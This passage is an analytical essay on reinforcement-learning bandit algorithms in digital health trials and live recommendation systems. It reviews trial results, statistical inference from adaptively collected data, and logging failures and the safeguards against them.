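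Data are also scarce. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app that Trella and colleagues tested, made two decisions a day for each of 79 people over 70 days, or 11,060 in all. A website with 1,000 requests a second makes that many decisions in about 11 seconds.

In a health trial, the reward that the algorithm learns from often differs from the outcome that matters. The app in the LowSalt4Life 2 trial aims to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt, but a phone cannot detect what is in a meal. In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) instead based the reward on whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a grocery store or restaurant. They warn that people who have learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, and the algorithm may then send them too few reminders. The trial also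 measures salt intake, so it can show whether the algorithm is earning more reward without improving anyone's diet.

### DIAMANTE

The DIAMANTE trial tested text messages that encourage walking among people with diabetes and symptoms of depression (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). It randomly assigned participants to three groups for 24 weeks. The control group received one message a week with a question about their mood. The random group also received up to two messages a day, one with feedback on their steps and one to motivate them, both picked at random. For the adaptive group, a Thompson sampling algorithm chose the type of each message and the time of day, using data such as the person's age, depression score and recent steps. It chose from 80 combinations, counting "no message" as a type.

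The estimated daily step count rose by 19% in the adaptive group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group, but the adaptive group started from a lower count.

| Group | Estimated daily steps, start | Estimated daily steps, end |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 3,616 |

At the end, the adaptive group walked only 46 more steps a day than the random group. The differences at the start were small enough to be due to chance, but if part of the adaptive group's low start was temporary, its steps would have risen later whatever messages it received. The raw first-day counts differ more, at 2,277 steps in the adaptive group and 3,471 in the random group.

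The significance test may also understate the uncertainty. The statistical model gives each person their own starting level but assumes that everyone in a group has the same trend. On that assumption, the adaptive group gained 3.3 more steps each day than the random group, with a standard error of about 0.85. If individual trends varied with a standard deviation of 10 steps per day, which adds up to 1,680 steps over the trial, the standard error would be about 2.1 and the difference would no longer be significant.

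Aguilera and colleagues planned to enrol 276 participants, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment and they enrolled 195. They analysed only the 168 who completed the trial as planned (a per-protocol analysis), excluding people who did not keep the app installed or whose step data were too sparse or implausible. Such exclusions can undo the benefit of random assignment. If frequent messages annoy the least active people and they delete the app, the average for those who remain goes up. The three groups ended up almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each one.

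The adaptive group also received more messages, averaging 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group, or about 48 more over the trial. Its algorithm chose "no message" for 6% of the feedback slots and 9% of the motivational slots, compared with about 20% and 24% in the random group. DIAMANTE cannot separate the effect of personalized messages from that of more messages, because it had no group that was always sent both messages, a fixed rule that would increase volume without any learning. There is some evidence against a simple effect of volume, since the control group got hardly any messages and its steps rose slightly faster than the random group's.

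The result also depended on where participants came from. The adaptive group's trend clearly differed from the other groups' trends among the 63 patients from public clinics in San Francisco, but the difference was not significant among the 105 people who joined online.

### REINFORCE

In the REINFORCE trial, described in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they opened them. For 29 of the patients, an algorithm assembled a daily text from five elements, including positive or negative framing, a reference to loved ones, and the number of days they had taken their medication in the past week. The other 31 received no messages. The analysis included all 60 randomized patients, an approach known as intention to treat.

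Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without them. This raw difference of 6.6 points had a wide 95% interval, from about −9 to +22, because patients varied so much. After Lauffenburger and colleagues adjusted for patients' baseline characteristics, the difference was 13.6 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 27.1. Adjustment can make a small trial more precise, but here it roughly doubled the estimate, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

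Even if the 13.6 points are right, they measure the effect of the whole messaging program. Lauffenburger and colleagues note that many earlier trials found that text messages help people take their medication. A daily text picked at random might have achieved some or all of the same gain, so the trial does not show whether the learning contributed to it.

### What the first HeartSteps trial supplied

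The HeartSteps app suggests physical activity during the day. Its developers have run four micro-randomized trials since 2015, in which the app randomly decides each time whether to send a suggestion, instead of assigning each person to a group once. The first trial used fixed probabilities, and the later ones used Thompson sampling.

When an app sends suggestions with fixed probabilities, researchers can compare what people did after a suggestion with what they did in similar situations without one. They can then fit a model to these comparisons and use it to simulate a participant, generating a plausible step count after each suggestion. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier HeartSteps simulators as linear models fitted to a previous trial. A team can test many versions of an algorithm on such a simulator,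 varying how much it explores or which features it uses, and reject bad versions before real people use them.

An earlier trial can also supply the prior, the distribution over model weights that Thompson sampling starts from. ADAPT, a physical activity trial scheduled to begin in fall 2026, uses data from a previous micro-randomized trial for both its prior and its simulator. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a separate learner for each of 75 people over 36 weeks. The reward is a weekly survey score for how people feel about being active, so the 12 decisions made each week share one score. Without the earlier data, each learner would have at most 36 scores to learn from, and some participants will skip surveys.

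Data from an earlier trial are less useful if the participants or the treatment change. The second and third HeartSteps trials enrolled heart patients in Seattle, who walked most around midday. The fourth enrolled overweight adults in Southern California after the pandemic began, and their steps peaked in the morning and late afternoon. Xu and colleagues left the first trial out of their simulator because it used a different kind of suggestion.

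A micro-randomized trial can show whether suggestions work and in which contexts. It cannot show how much the learning algorithm adds, because it does not compare people who have the algorithm with people who don't.

### Oralytics: smoothing and pooling

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Twice a day, its algorithm decided whether to send a prompt encouraging the person to brush well, and a Bluetooth toothbrush scored their brushing quality in seconds. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes an earlier 28-day study of 32 people that helped the team design the algorithm. The algorithm's reward included an estimate of how each prompt would affect later brushing, which partly makes up for a contextual bandit's assumption that actions have no later effects.

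The algorithm was a smoothed form of Thompson sampling. A prompt's advantage is the expected reward with the prompt minus the expected reward without it. Oralytics used

probability of a prompt = average of ρ(advantage) over the posterior

where ρ is a smooth S-shaped curve. If ρ jumped straight from 0 to 1 at an advantage of zero, the average would be the probability that the advantage is positive, as in ordinary Thompson sampling.

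The smoothing makes a difference when prompts have little effect. Suppose the posterior for the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a prompt with probability 0.98 if the posterior is centered at +1 second and 0.02 if it is centered at −1 second. If the true advantage is zero, the estimate can fall on either side of zero by chance, so two runs of the same trial could end with nearly opposite policies. With the curve 1/(1 + e^(−x/5)), chosen here for illustration, the two probabilities would be about 0.55 and 0.45, so the runs would end with similar policies and the trial would be easier to replicate. The drawback is that when a prompt does add one second, the smoothed algorithm sends it only slightly more than half the time.

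Every Sunday, the algorithm updated a single model with data from all participants. People who joined late therefore started with a policy already trained on earlier participants' data. Pooling does not account for differences between people, but a separate learner for each person would have had only 140 decisions to learn from.

Trella and colleagues checked the choice to pool participants' data after the trial. They fitted a model of brushing to each of the 72 participants with usable data, then simulated the trial 500 times with pooling and 500 times without. The average brushing score was 69.72 seconds with pooling and 69.38 without. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is probably not due to random variation in the simulations, but a third of a second is unlikely to affect dental health. At the 25th percentile of participants, the scores were 43.05 seconds with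 pooling and 43.02 without, a difference too small to detect.

### The missing Oralytics results and the second trial

Trella and colleagues left the trial's main analysis to a later paper, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. That analysis could not measure the benefit of learning, because the trial had no group without the learning algorithm. The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a single group.

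Many prompts also came too late. The app timed them by the brushing times that participants had given before the trial. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,808 mornings and evenings on which a person both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Those prompts came too late to improve the brushing, which made any real effect harder for the algorithm to learn.

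In a second trial, now under way, the system learns what time to send a prompt but decides at random, with probability 0.5, whether to send it. Gullapalli and colleagues report early data from 20 participants. The learned time was within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the time the participant originally gave. This comparison may favor the learned times, because prompts went out at those times and some people may have brushed in response.

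Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a planned enrollment of 230 and a completion date of September 2027. According to MedPath, the control group receives standard brushing instruction and feedback without the personalized coaching. Like REINFORCE, the trial will therefore measure the effect of a whole program.

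### StayWell: a learner close to random choice

StayWell was a 60-day program of text messages for depression and anxiety. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 1,121 adults in three groups. Everyone was asked daily to rate their mood. The random group also got tips of a random type at a random time of day. The adaptive group got tips chosen by a separate learner for each person, with the mood rating as the reward.

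Depression scores fell by 27% in the adaptive group, 23% in the random group and 24% in the control group. The differences between groups were not significant for depression or anxiety. Without the control group, the 27% drop might have been attributed to the algorithm.

The learner seems to have hardly changed what people received. With six types of tip, a "no tip" option and about 58 days per person, random choice gives each option about eight days. Each option also averaged about eight days in the adaptive group, and the most that anyone received of a single type was 18, the same as in the random group. An algorithm that had found a person's favorite type would have sent it much more often. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that using a separate learner for each person may have left each one with too little data. People in the adaptive group answered 74% of the mood requests on average,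 which gave each learner about 43 ratings.

A coding error led the team to remove 97 people from the adaptive group, yet this group still ended up as large as the others. All 378 of its members have an answer on record about past mental health treatment, compared with 142 of the 377 in the random group. The team may have refilled the adaptive group after adding this question to the survey. If so, the two groups were not fully randomized against each other, which is another reason they may have differed.

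### PEARL: equal numbers of messages

The largest of these trials, PEARL, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in 2024 and assigned them to four groups (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). One group received no nudges, and the other three received one a day from the same library of messages. For one of those three, the system chose the theme and time at random. For another, it followed a fixed rule based on each person's answers to a survey about what kept them from exercising. For the last, a bandit chose among 12 combinations of theme and time, using a model that it retrained every week on everyone's data.

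Over the first month, the bandit group gained 218 more daily steps than the random group, a significant difference. The main outcome was the change by the second month, when the difference had shrunk to 147 steps (95% interval about −15 to 309) and was no longer significant. The bandit group gained 135 more steps than the fixed-rule group, which was also not a significant difference. The fixed-rule group gained only 12 more steps than the random group, so using a survey to personalize the messages had little or no effect.

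The group without nudges gained 390 steps in the first month, which was more than the bandit's improvement over random choice. This gain may have come from joining a study or from the season, since the trial began in winter and ran into summer. Someone who only compared steps before and after would have attributed a gain of 676 steps to the bandit.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because the reward counted only the 24 hours after each nudge, so the bandit was not rewarded for building lasting habits. The second-month result is also compatible with a lasting benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. The team planned for 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps. It analysed about 1,950, but given the variation it observed, the chance of detecting such a difference was only about two in three.

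The analysis covered only the 7,711 people (57% of those enrolled) who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. Lee and colleagues also registered the trial retrospectively, so its registration does not protect against choosing an outcome after seeing the data.

The description of the bandit is also contradictory. The paper defines ε as the probability of a random choice and sets it at 0.7 or 0.8, but it also treats lower values of ε as more exploration. If the bandit chose at random on three days in four, and each nudge affected only that day's steps, its choices on the remaining days would have had to add about 870 steps each to produce the average gain of 218. If it chose at random on one day in four, its choices on the other days would have had to add about 290 steps each, which is more believable.

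### Which comparison isolates learning

To isolate the benefit of learning, a trial has to compare users who get messages from a learning system with users who get the same kinds of messages, equally often, from a system that does not learn from their responses.

| Trial | People analysed | Learner compared with | Equal number of messages? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMANTE | 168 | Random choice; weekly mood message | No, learner sent 18% more than random choice | Steps rose faster with the learner |
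| REINFORCE | 60 | No messages | No | Adherence 13.6 points higher after adjustment |
| StayWell | 1,121 | Random choice; mood requests only | Yes, against random choice | No significant difference |
| PEARL | 7,711 | Random choice; fixed rule; no nudges | Yes, against random choice and fixed rule | No significant difference from random choice or fixed rule |

Three of these trials compared a learner with random choice, and two of them, StayWell and PEARL, sent about the same number of messages in each group. Neither found that learning significantly improved its main outcome. StayWell is weak evidence against learning because its learner behaved much like random choice. PEARL is more informative, and its result is consistent with anything from no benefit to about 300 extra steps a day. The table is not complete, but Lee and colleagues report that most earlier studies of personalized activity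 apps had between 13 and 220 participants, too few to detect an effect of the size PEARL was designed to detect.

LowSalt4Life 2 will also compare a learner with a fixed rule. After two months, the trial will re-randomize the participants who receive reminders. Half will continue with the fixed rule, which sends a reminder on 80% of visits to a store or restaurant, and half will switch to the learner. The two groups may receive different numbers of reminders, but if the learner achieves the same salt intake with fewer reminders, that is also a benefit.

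None of these trials compared a learned policy that keeps updating to a frozen copy of the same policy. PEARL's fixed rule came from a survey, so its results do not show how well a frozen learned policy would have done. If outcomes varied as much as in PEARL, a trial that made this comparison would need about 10,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 100 steps a day.

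## What data gathered by a learning algorithm can prove afterwards

PEARL could measure its bandit's effect by comparing whole groups of people. Researchers often have more detailed questions, such as which messages worked, for whom, and whether the patterns an algorithm found were real. Answering these requires analysing the learner's own log. The first Oralytics trial had a single group, so its log is the only evidence. Such data must be analysed with special care, because what the learner collected later depended on its early results.

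Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first try succeeded. Half the time the first try fails, the learner stops, and its average is 0. A quarter of the time it gets a success and then a failure, for an average of 0.5. In the remaining quarter both tries succeed, for an average of 1. The expected average is

½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375

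instead of 0.5, although every record is correct. After good luck the learner collects more data, which tends to bring the average back down. After bad luck it stops, and the low average stands.

If the learner randomizes, inverse propensity scoring can remove this bias. Suppose it tries again with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The expected average is then 0.4, but dividing each result by its propensity and averaging over both rounds gives an expected value of exactly 0.5. This makes the estimate noisier. One time in 40, the first try fails, the learner tries again anyway and succeeds. That success counts as 10, so averaging over the two rounds gives an estimated success rate of 500%.

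The bias in a plain average fades if the learner keeps trying the action, so bias is seldom the main problem after thousands of decisions, but the confidence interval can still be wrong.

### Why a near-tie breaks the usual interval

A standard 95% interval assumes that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, studied algorithms that update after each batch of decisions and give every action a fixed minimum probability. They proved that the assumption holds for the difference between two actions if one is better, but fails under epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods if the two are equally good, however large the batches are.

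The algorithm ends up choosing a clear winner at a predictable rate across repeats of the experiment, but if two actions are tied, early luck determines which one gets most of the later data. Suppose two messages each get a reply half the time. The algorithm sends each to 50 people, and by chance message A comes out 10 points ahead. If the algorithm splits the next 100 people evenly, A's false lead shrinks to 5 points on average. If it sends A to 90 of them, the lead shrinks only to 6 points, because 50 of the 60 results for B still come from the unlucky first batch. A smaller false lead would have shifted fewer people in the second batch to A and faded faster. Thompson sampling therefore preserves large early errors more than small ones, which makes extreme results more common than under a bell curve.

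Exact ties are rare, but a difference that is small compared with the noise has nearly the same effect. In simulations of Thompson sampling over 25 batches, standard intervals too often failed to contain the true difference when it was this small. Differences in health apps are often this small. In the settings that Trella and colleagues gave the Oralytics algorithm, the noise in a single brushing score has a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, while a prompt may add only a second or two.

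### Repairs to the analysis

Zhang and colleagues proposed analysing each batch separately. The learner sets its probabilities before a batch starts, so results within the batch cannot influence who gets which action. For each batch, the analyst computes the difference between the two actions and divides it by its standard error. The analyst then adds up these scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of batches. If 25 batches each show a difference of half a standard error in the same direction, the combined score is 25 × 0.5/√25 = 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level.

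This method also works when rewards rise or fall for everybody. Suppose two walking messages, A and B, are equally good, and people's daily steps rise from 4,000 in spring to 5,000 in summer. The learner sends the messages equally often in spring, then sends A on 90% of days in a summer period of the same length. The overall averages are 4,643 steps for A and 4,167 for B, even though the two messages have the same average within each season.

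In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2021) analyse all the data together and use adaptive weighting. They compute a doubly robust score for each decision, and the variance of these scores grows as the propensity (the learner's probability of choosing the action) falls. At a propensity of 4%, a score has about 25 times the variance it would have if the learner were certain to choose the action. Weighting each score in proportion to the square root of its propensity, here 0.2, offsets this difference. The total variance then depends much less on how the learner's probabilities changed over time.

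Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with batches of 25. When there was no true difference, adaptive weighting produced too many false alarms with up to about 300 observations but was reliable from about 500. It had slightly more power than the batch method when rewards were stable, but it has no guarantee when rewards change over time.

Neither method allows a team to check the results every week and stop once they look significant. With ordinary 95% intervals, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Intervals like those from OFUL's confidence set hold at all times simultaneously, so the team can stop whenever it likes, but they are much wider. In the same simulations, a test based on OFUL's bound had very low power.

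### Limits on action probabilities

No analysis can compare two actions if the learner only ever chose one of them, so trial teams usually set lower and upper limits on each action's probability. With two actions, the number of decisions needed to measure their difference is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of them. The table shows what happens when an algorithm has strong evidence that a prompt helps and sends it as often as the limits allow.

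| Limits | Decisions needed, relative to an even split | Share of the prompt's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.6 times | 20% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.8 times | 10% |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 5.3 times | 5% |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 25 times | 1% |

*reBandit* (2024), which describes an algorithm for reducing cannabis use, limits the probability of sending a prompt to between 0.2 and 0.8. The simulations for Oralytics in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the deployed version set the probability with an S-shaped curve that levels off before it reaches 0 or 1. If a prompt adds two seconds of good brushing, limits of 0.1 and 0.9 reduce good brushing by at most 0.2 seconds per session, compared with an average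 score of about 70.

Limits on the probabilities can also help the learning algorithm itself. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) explains that they keep the algorithm from locking into one policy, as well as making later analysis possible. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues plan to use in the ADAPT trial fits many versions of its model and uses the share that favor a suggestion as the probability of sending it. Without limits, if every version favored the same choice in a situation, the algorithm would always make that choice there and could no longer compare it with the alternative.

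### Two runs, two policies

Limits on action probabilities keep some data coming in on every action, but an algorithm can still behave differently from one run to the next. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two decisions per person. At the first decision, the app prompts people with probability 0.5, and the prompt has no effect. An epsilon-greedy algorithm then pools everyone's results and, at the second decision, favors whichever option did better. By then, each prompt lowers the reward by 0.25.

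The first-round averages differ only by luck, but the algorithm reacts only to the sign of the difference. With ε at 10%, half of all trials go on to prompt 95% of people, with an average reward per decision of about −0.119, and the other half prompt 5%, with an average of about −0.006. Enrolling 100,000 people makes the first-round difference smaller but doesn't prevent this split. A team that runs one trial sees one of these results with a narrow interval around it, and nothing in the data suggests that a repeat could give the other. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of a second prompt can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

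Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm replicable if the policies from two independent runs get closer and closer as the number of participants grows. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann sampling, meets this definition. It sends a prompt with probability

π_min + (1 − 2π_min) / (1 + e^(−s × estimated advantage))

where π_min is the lower limit and s sets the steepness of the curve. With 100,000 people, the lucky difference is typically about 0.006. At s = 10 and a lower limit of 5%, this moves the probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. The steepness has to stay fixed, because a curve that gets steeper as the trial grows approaches a sudden jump. Oralytics smoothed its version of Thompson sampling for the same reason.

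In another simulation, earlier treatments affected how people responded later, which the bandit's model ignored. The bandit made 50 decisions for each person. Under epsilon-greedy, ordinary 95% intervals for the average reward contained the correct value in 61.1% of trials with 100 people, but in only 23.1% of trials with 1,000. The larger trials did worse because the variance estimated by the standard formula fell by a factor of ten, while the actual variance between trials fell by only a factor of five. Under softmax exploration with 1,000 people, the ordinary intervals contained the correct value in 93.8% of trials. Intervals from a corrected formula, which allows for each person's results influencing how the algorithm treats everyone else, did so in 95.5%.

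An unstable policy does much less harm if the analyst's model of rewards is correct, but in practice the model rarely is. Gazi and colleagues point out that designers often choose a model they know is too simple, because a more flexible one would react to noise when data are scarce.

### Did Oralytics learn anything?

A team can simulate the hundreds of repeat trials that it cannot run. Trella and colleagues did this to check whether the Oralytics algorithm had really learned when prompts help. They looked at 16 situations, which combined the time of day, the past week's brushing (28 or 100 seconds), the share of recent occasions with a prompt (20% or 45%), and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each situation, they tracked the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's advantage, divided by the estimate's uncertainty, through the weekly updates.

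1. They took the models they had fitted to 72 participants and altered them so that prompts had no average effect in that situation. They kept the effects in other situations as close as possible to the original ones.
2. They ran the whole trial 500 times with these altered participants, using the same algorithm and the real enrollment dates.
3. They compared the estimates from the real trial with those from the 500 simulated ones.

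The real estimates rose above the simulated ones in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. This is evidence that the algorithm had learned that prompts helped in that situation. In the morning, for people who had brushed almost ideally, received many prompts and opened the app, the same comparison supported the algorithm's conclusion that prompts were ineffective.

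The estimated advantage of morning prompts also rose during the trial for poor brushers who had received many prompts and not opened the app. The simulated trials, in which prompts had no effect in that situation, produced very similar estimates, so the rise is weak evidence that prompts helped, even though it looks convincing on a plot.

Trella and colleagues attribute this illusion to chance, but the algorithm's model may also have contributed. The model has only five weights for a prompt's advantage, so it cannot estimate that advantage independently in each of 16 situations, and a real effect in the evening can raise the estimate for the morning.

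The positive findings deserve some caution too. Trella and colleagues compared the estimates by plotting them, and 16 tests that each had a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about one on average. They also assume in their simulator that prompts never make anyone brush worse.

### If the reward model is wrong

A wrong model can lead two runs of the same algorithm to different policies, even when one action is clearly better. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common contexts, x = 1 and x = −4. In both contexts, the average reward is 0.5 for action A and 1/12 for action B. The algorithm is LinUCB, with each action given at least a 1% probability of being chosen. Its model assumes that each action's reward is an unknown weight times x, with no constant term.

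Suppose LinUCB happens to choose A mostly at x = 1 early on. A's fitted weight is then close to 0.5, which gives about the right reward at x = 1 but predicts a reward near −2 at x = −4. LinUCB therefore chooses B at x = −4, and the data it collects there support its prediction for B. If it starts by choosing A mostly at x = −4, A's weight is about −0.125, and LinUCB settles on B at x = 1. Either way, about half of the people keep getting the worse action. In 2,500 simulated runs of 10,000 decisions each, the policies fell into two clusters.

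Inverse propensity weights correct the bias in the later analysis, but the errors in the estimates do not follow a bell curve, because the estimates from one cluster are much noisier than those from the other. In this model, noise at x = −4 counts four times as much as noise at x = 1. If the algorithm seldom chose an action at x = −4, the few results there also carry a weight of 100.

Guo and Xu prove that weighted estimates have valid confidence intervals, even if the reward model is wrong, as long as the inverse of each action's probability stabilizes as the data grow. Bandits that ignore context meet this condition if one action is best on average. Contextual bandits meet it if their rule for choosing actions is smooth enough and gives every action a fixed minimum probability.

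A simulation based on the first HeartSteps trial tested the method on the question of whether activity suggestions work less well as the burden of earlier ones builds up, when the algorithm sees only a noisy measurement of that burden. The data came from random choice, either of two softmax learners, or a context-free epsilon-greedy learner that explored less over time. After 10,000 decisions, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.6% to 95.1% of 2,000 runs, depending on how the data were collected.

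A real trial would be harder than the simulation, which drew each context independently from the records of 37 participants, so sending a suggestion never increased the burden at the next decision. The theory also assumes that the analyst knows how noisy the measurements are. In tests on artificial data, the intervals for the epsilon-greedy learner were slightly unreliable in two of five environments.

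### Reward now or evidence later

Researchers disagree about how much reward a learner should give up to make its data easier to analyse. Zhang and colleagues want designers of health trials to prioritise replicability, because decisions about wider use depend on results that hold up when someone repeats the trial. Guo and Xu add that the usual reason for reducing exploration, that the learner has found the best action by then, is weaker when the model is wrong. The learner may instead have settled on a poor policy, as LinUCB does in their example, and less exploration then leaves less data that could reveal the mistake.

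People who put current users first can cite the simulation with 50 decisions per person. With 1,000 people, the average reward was 0.46 for epsilon-greedy, 0.213 for softmax exploration, and 0.049 for a fair coin. Softmax exploration, the replicable algorithm, therefore gained about 60% less over random choice than epsilon-greedy did. The standard deviation between epsilon-greedy trials was only about 0.04, so even an unlucky trial would almost certainly have given its participants a higher average reward than softmax exploration. A steeper softmax curve might have recovered some of the difference.

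The loss of reward can also be negligible. In a simulation based on Oralytics, average brushing scores were 94.1 seconds with epsilon-greedy and 93.96 with softmax exploration, a difference small enough to be simulation noise. Ordinary intervals worked well for both, so smoothing also gained little. A team may not know before its trial which of the two cases applies. Gazi and colleagues list how to balance reward and replicability as an open question.

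Whether probability limits are worthwhile depends largely on how many people will use the results. Suppose a prompt adds two seconds of good brushing, and limits of 0.1 and 0.9 lose 0.2 seconds at each of Oralytics' 11,060 decisions, or about 2,200 seconds in total. If health services would later offer the app to 10,000 people for the same 70 days, wrongly concluding that prompts do not work would lose 2.8 million seconds. The limits are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of that mistake by 0.08 percentage points. A news site has much less reason to gather precise evidence about a headline it will remove the next day.

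## Failures in operation and the safeguards that caught them

A learner's log in a live system sometimes contains errors, but every method for analysing the log relies on it being correct. Because the learner also trains on this log, an error changes what the next users see. The most detailed public accounts of such failures come from the engineers who ran the systems at Microsoft, Cursor and in a few health trials.

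Agarwal and colleagues measured how much damage some common faults do. They added a fault to the training portion of one day's MSN data and trained a policy on the result. They then compared the policy's performance predicted from the training data with its performance on held-out data from the same day. Without a fault, the two figures differed by no more than 5%.

| Fault added to the training data | Predicted performance, as a multiple of tested performance |
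|---|---|
| Browsing history replaced by default values on 20% of visits | 1.2 |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive early | 1.3 |
| Readers' demographic data deleted | 2.4 |
| Actions overridden on 10% of visits, with the old propensities kept | 3.0 |
| The learner's choice included among the features | 8.7 |

### Clicks that arrive early

Clickbait can gain an advantage simply because people click on it quickly. Suppose two new headlines are each shown to 100 visitors a minute, and 5% of those visitors eventually click. Readers click on the first headline within seconds, but on the second about six minutes later, after looking over the rest of the page. After five minutes, the site has recorded 25 clicks on the first and none on the second. A learner that trains on clicks as they arrive will favor the first, and may then show the second too rarely to correct the mistake.

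The Decision Service prevents this by waiting the same amount of time for clicks on every visit. With MSN's ten-minute wait, both headlines in the example enter training with five clicks per hundred visits. The wait has to be long enough for the slower clicks, since a two-minute wait would miss every click on the second headline. With the ten-minute wait, the learner's newest data is always at least ten minutes old.

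In the test on MSN data, the error from early clicks rose from 1.3 to 1.7 when the learner stayed equally sensitive to new data all day, as the learner at Complex did. High sensitivity helps a learner keep up with the news, but it also makes the order in which results arrive matter more.

### Overrides and altered features

MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, which overrides the learner's choice. Many logging systems record the locked story but keep the propensity of the headline it replaced. With ten headlines and 33% exploration, that propensity is about 0.70 on most visits and 0.033 on the rest. Inverse propensity scoring divides each click by the recorded propensity, so a click on the locked story counts as ten clicks on average, when it should count as one. If editors lock 10% of visits, a policy that would always choose the locked stories looks 1.9 times as good as it is.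 With 20 headlines, it looks 2.9 times as good.

The largest error in the table has a similar cause. If the features reveal which headline the learner chose, a policy can score well in training by repeating that choice. It then matches the log on every visit, so its estimated click rate is the sum of all the headlines' click rates. The policy can't do this in live use, because no headline has been chosen yet when it has to decide.

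The Decision Service prevents both errors by logging at the point of decision. The program that draws the action also sends the context, the action and its propensity to the log before any other program can alter them. The log then records the choice accurately, but the reader of a locked page still never saw the headline the learner chose.

Microsoft's support chatbot avoided that problem by applying its rules before the learner chose. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*. The learner decided whether to offer a solution, ask a clarifying question or give up. In the original design, other parts of the program could restrict its options, bypass it or replace its decision. The team kept only the essential rules as fixed limits, such as connecting users to a human agent when they ask for one.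 Many of the other rules were guesses by the original developers, such as a preference for scripted dialogues over support articles. The new design could use such guesses as a starting policy, which the learner could then change.

The chatbot also logs the options that its rules exclude, so before relaxing a rule, the team can see which conversations would gain new options. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest keeping the probability of choosing newly allowed options low until the model has trained on them.

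Features can also change between the decision and the training. Suppose a new reader clicks on a football story, and a separate program adds football to the reader's history before the learner trains. The training record then shows a known football fan choosing football, although the site knew nothing about this reader when it picked the story. HeartSteps, the walking app, had a similar fault. Its algorithm used estimates when recent step counts were late, and the real counts later overwrote the estimates. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers could not reconstruct the basis for those decisions. The fix in both cases is to save the values the algorithm used and never replace them.

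If the learner's data is kept in an ordinary diagnostic log, a developer can easily break it by renaming a field without realising that a model trains on it. Karampatziakis and colleagues therefore recommend a separate channel for that data.

### Replaying decisions from the log

A learner that chooses at random and changes every few minutes is hard to debug because rerunning it normally gives a different result. The Decision Service makes its random choices reproducible by drawing each action with a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same number from the same starting value, or seed. The seed combines identifiers for the visit and the application. The system also records which policy made each decision, the order in which the learner processed events, and every reset of the learning rate.

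Engineers can rerun the whole history offline and look for the first point where the rerun differs from what happened live. Agarwal and colleagues found dropped data this way. They also traced a badly performing MSN model to a bug in Vowpal Wabbit, the learning program. They had started the model from an earlier one trained on too narrow a range of data, and the bug restricted the new model's predictions to a range that didn't fit the actual rewards.

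The support chatbot built its random seed from the user's identifier and the text of the question, so that people who repeated a question would get the same answer. At one point, the identifier went blank for a large share of users, and the team's offline estimates stopped matching live results. Affected users who typed the same question all had the same seed and got the same action. The log might record a propensity of 0.5 for that action, even though the system chose it every time one of these users asked that question.

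The team added statistical tests that compare the logged probabilities with the actions taken. A test that pools all questions could miss the fault, because different questions still had different seeds and an action with a propensity of 0.5 could come up about half the time overall. The fault would be obvious only within a single common question.

The health trials used replay as a routine check. Ghosh and colleagues report that after each update, the teams behind Oralytics and MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, recalculated the model from the stored data and confirmed that it matched the one in use.

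### News shifts and rollback

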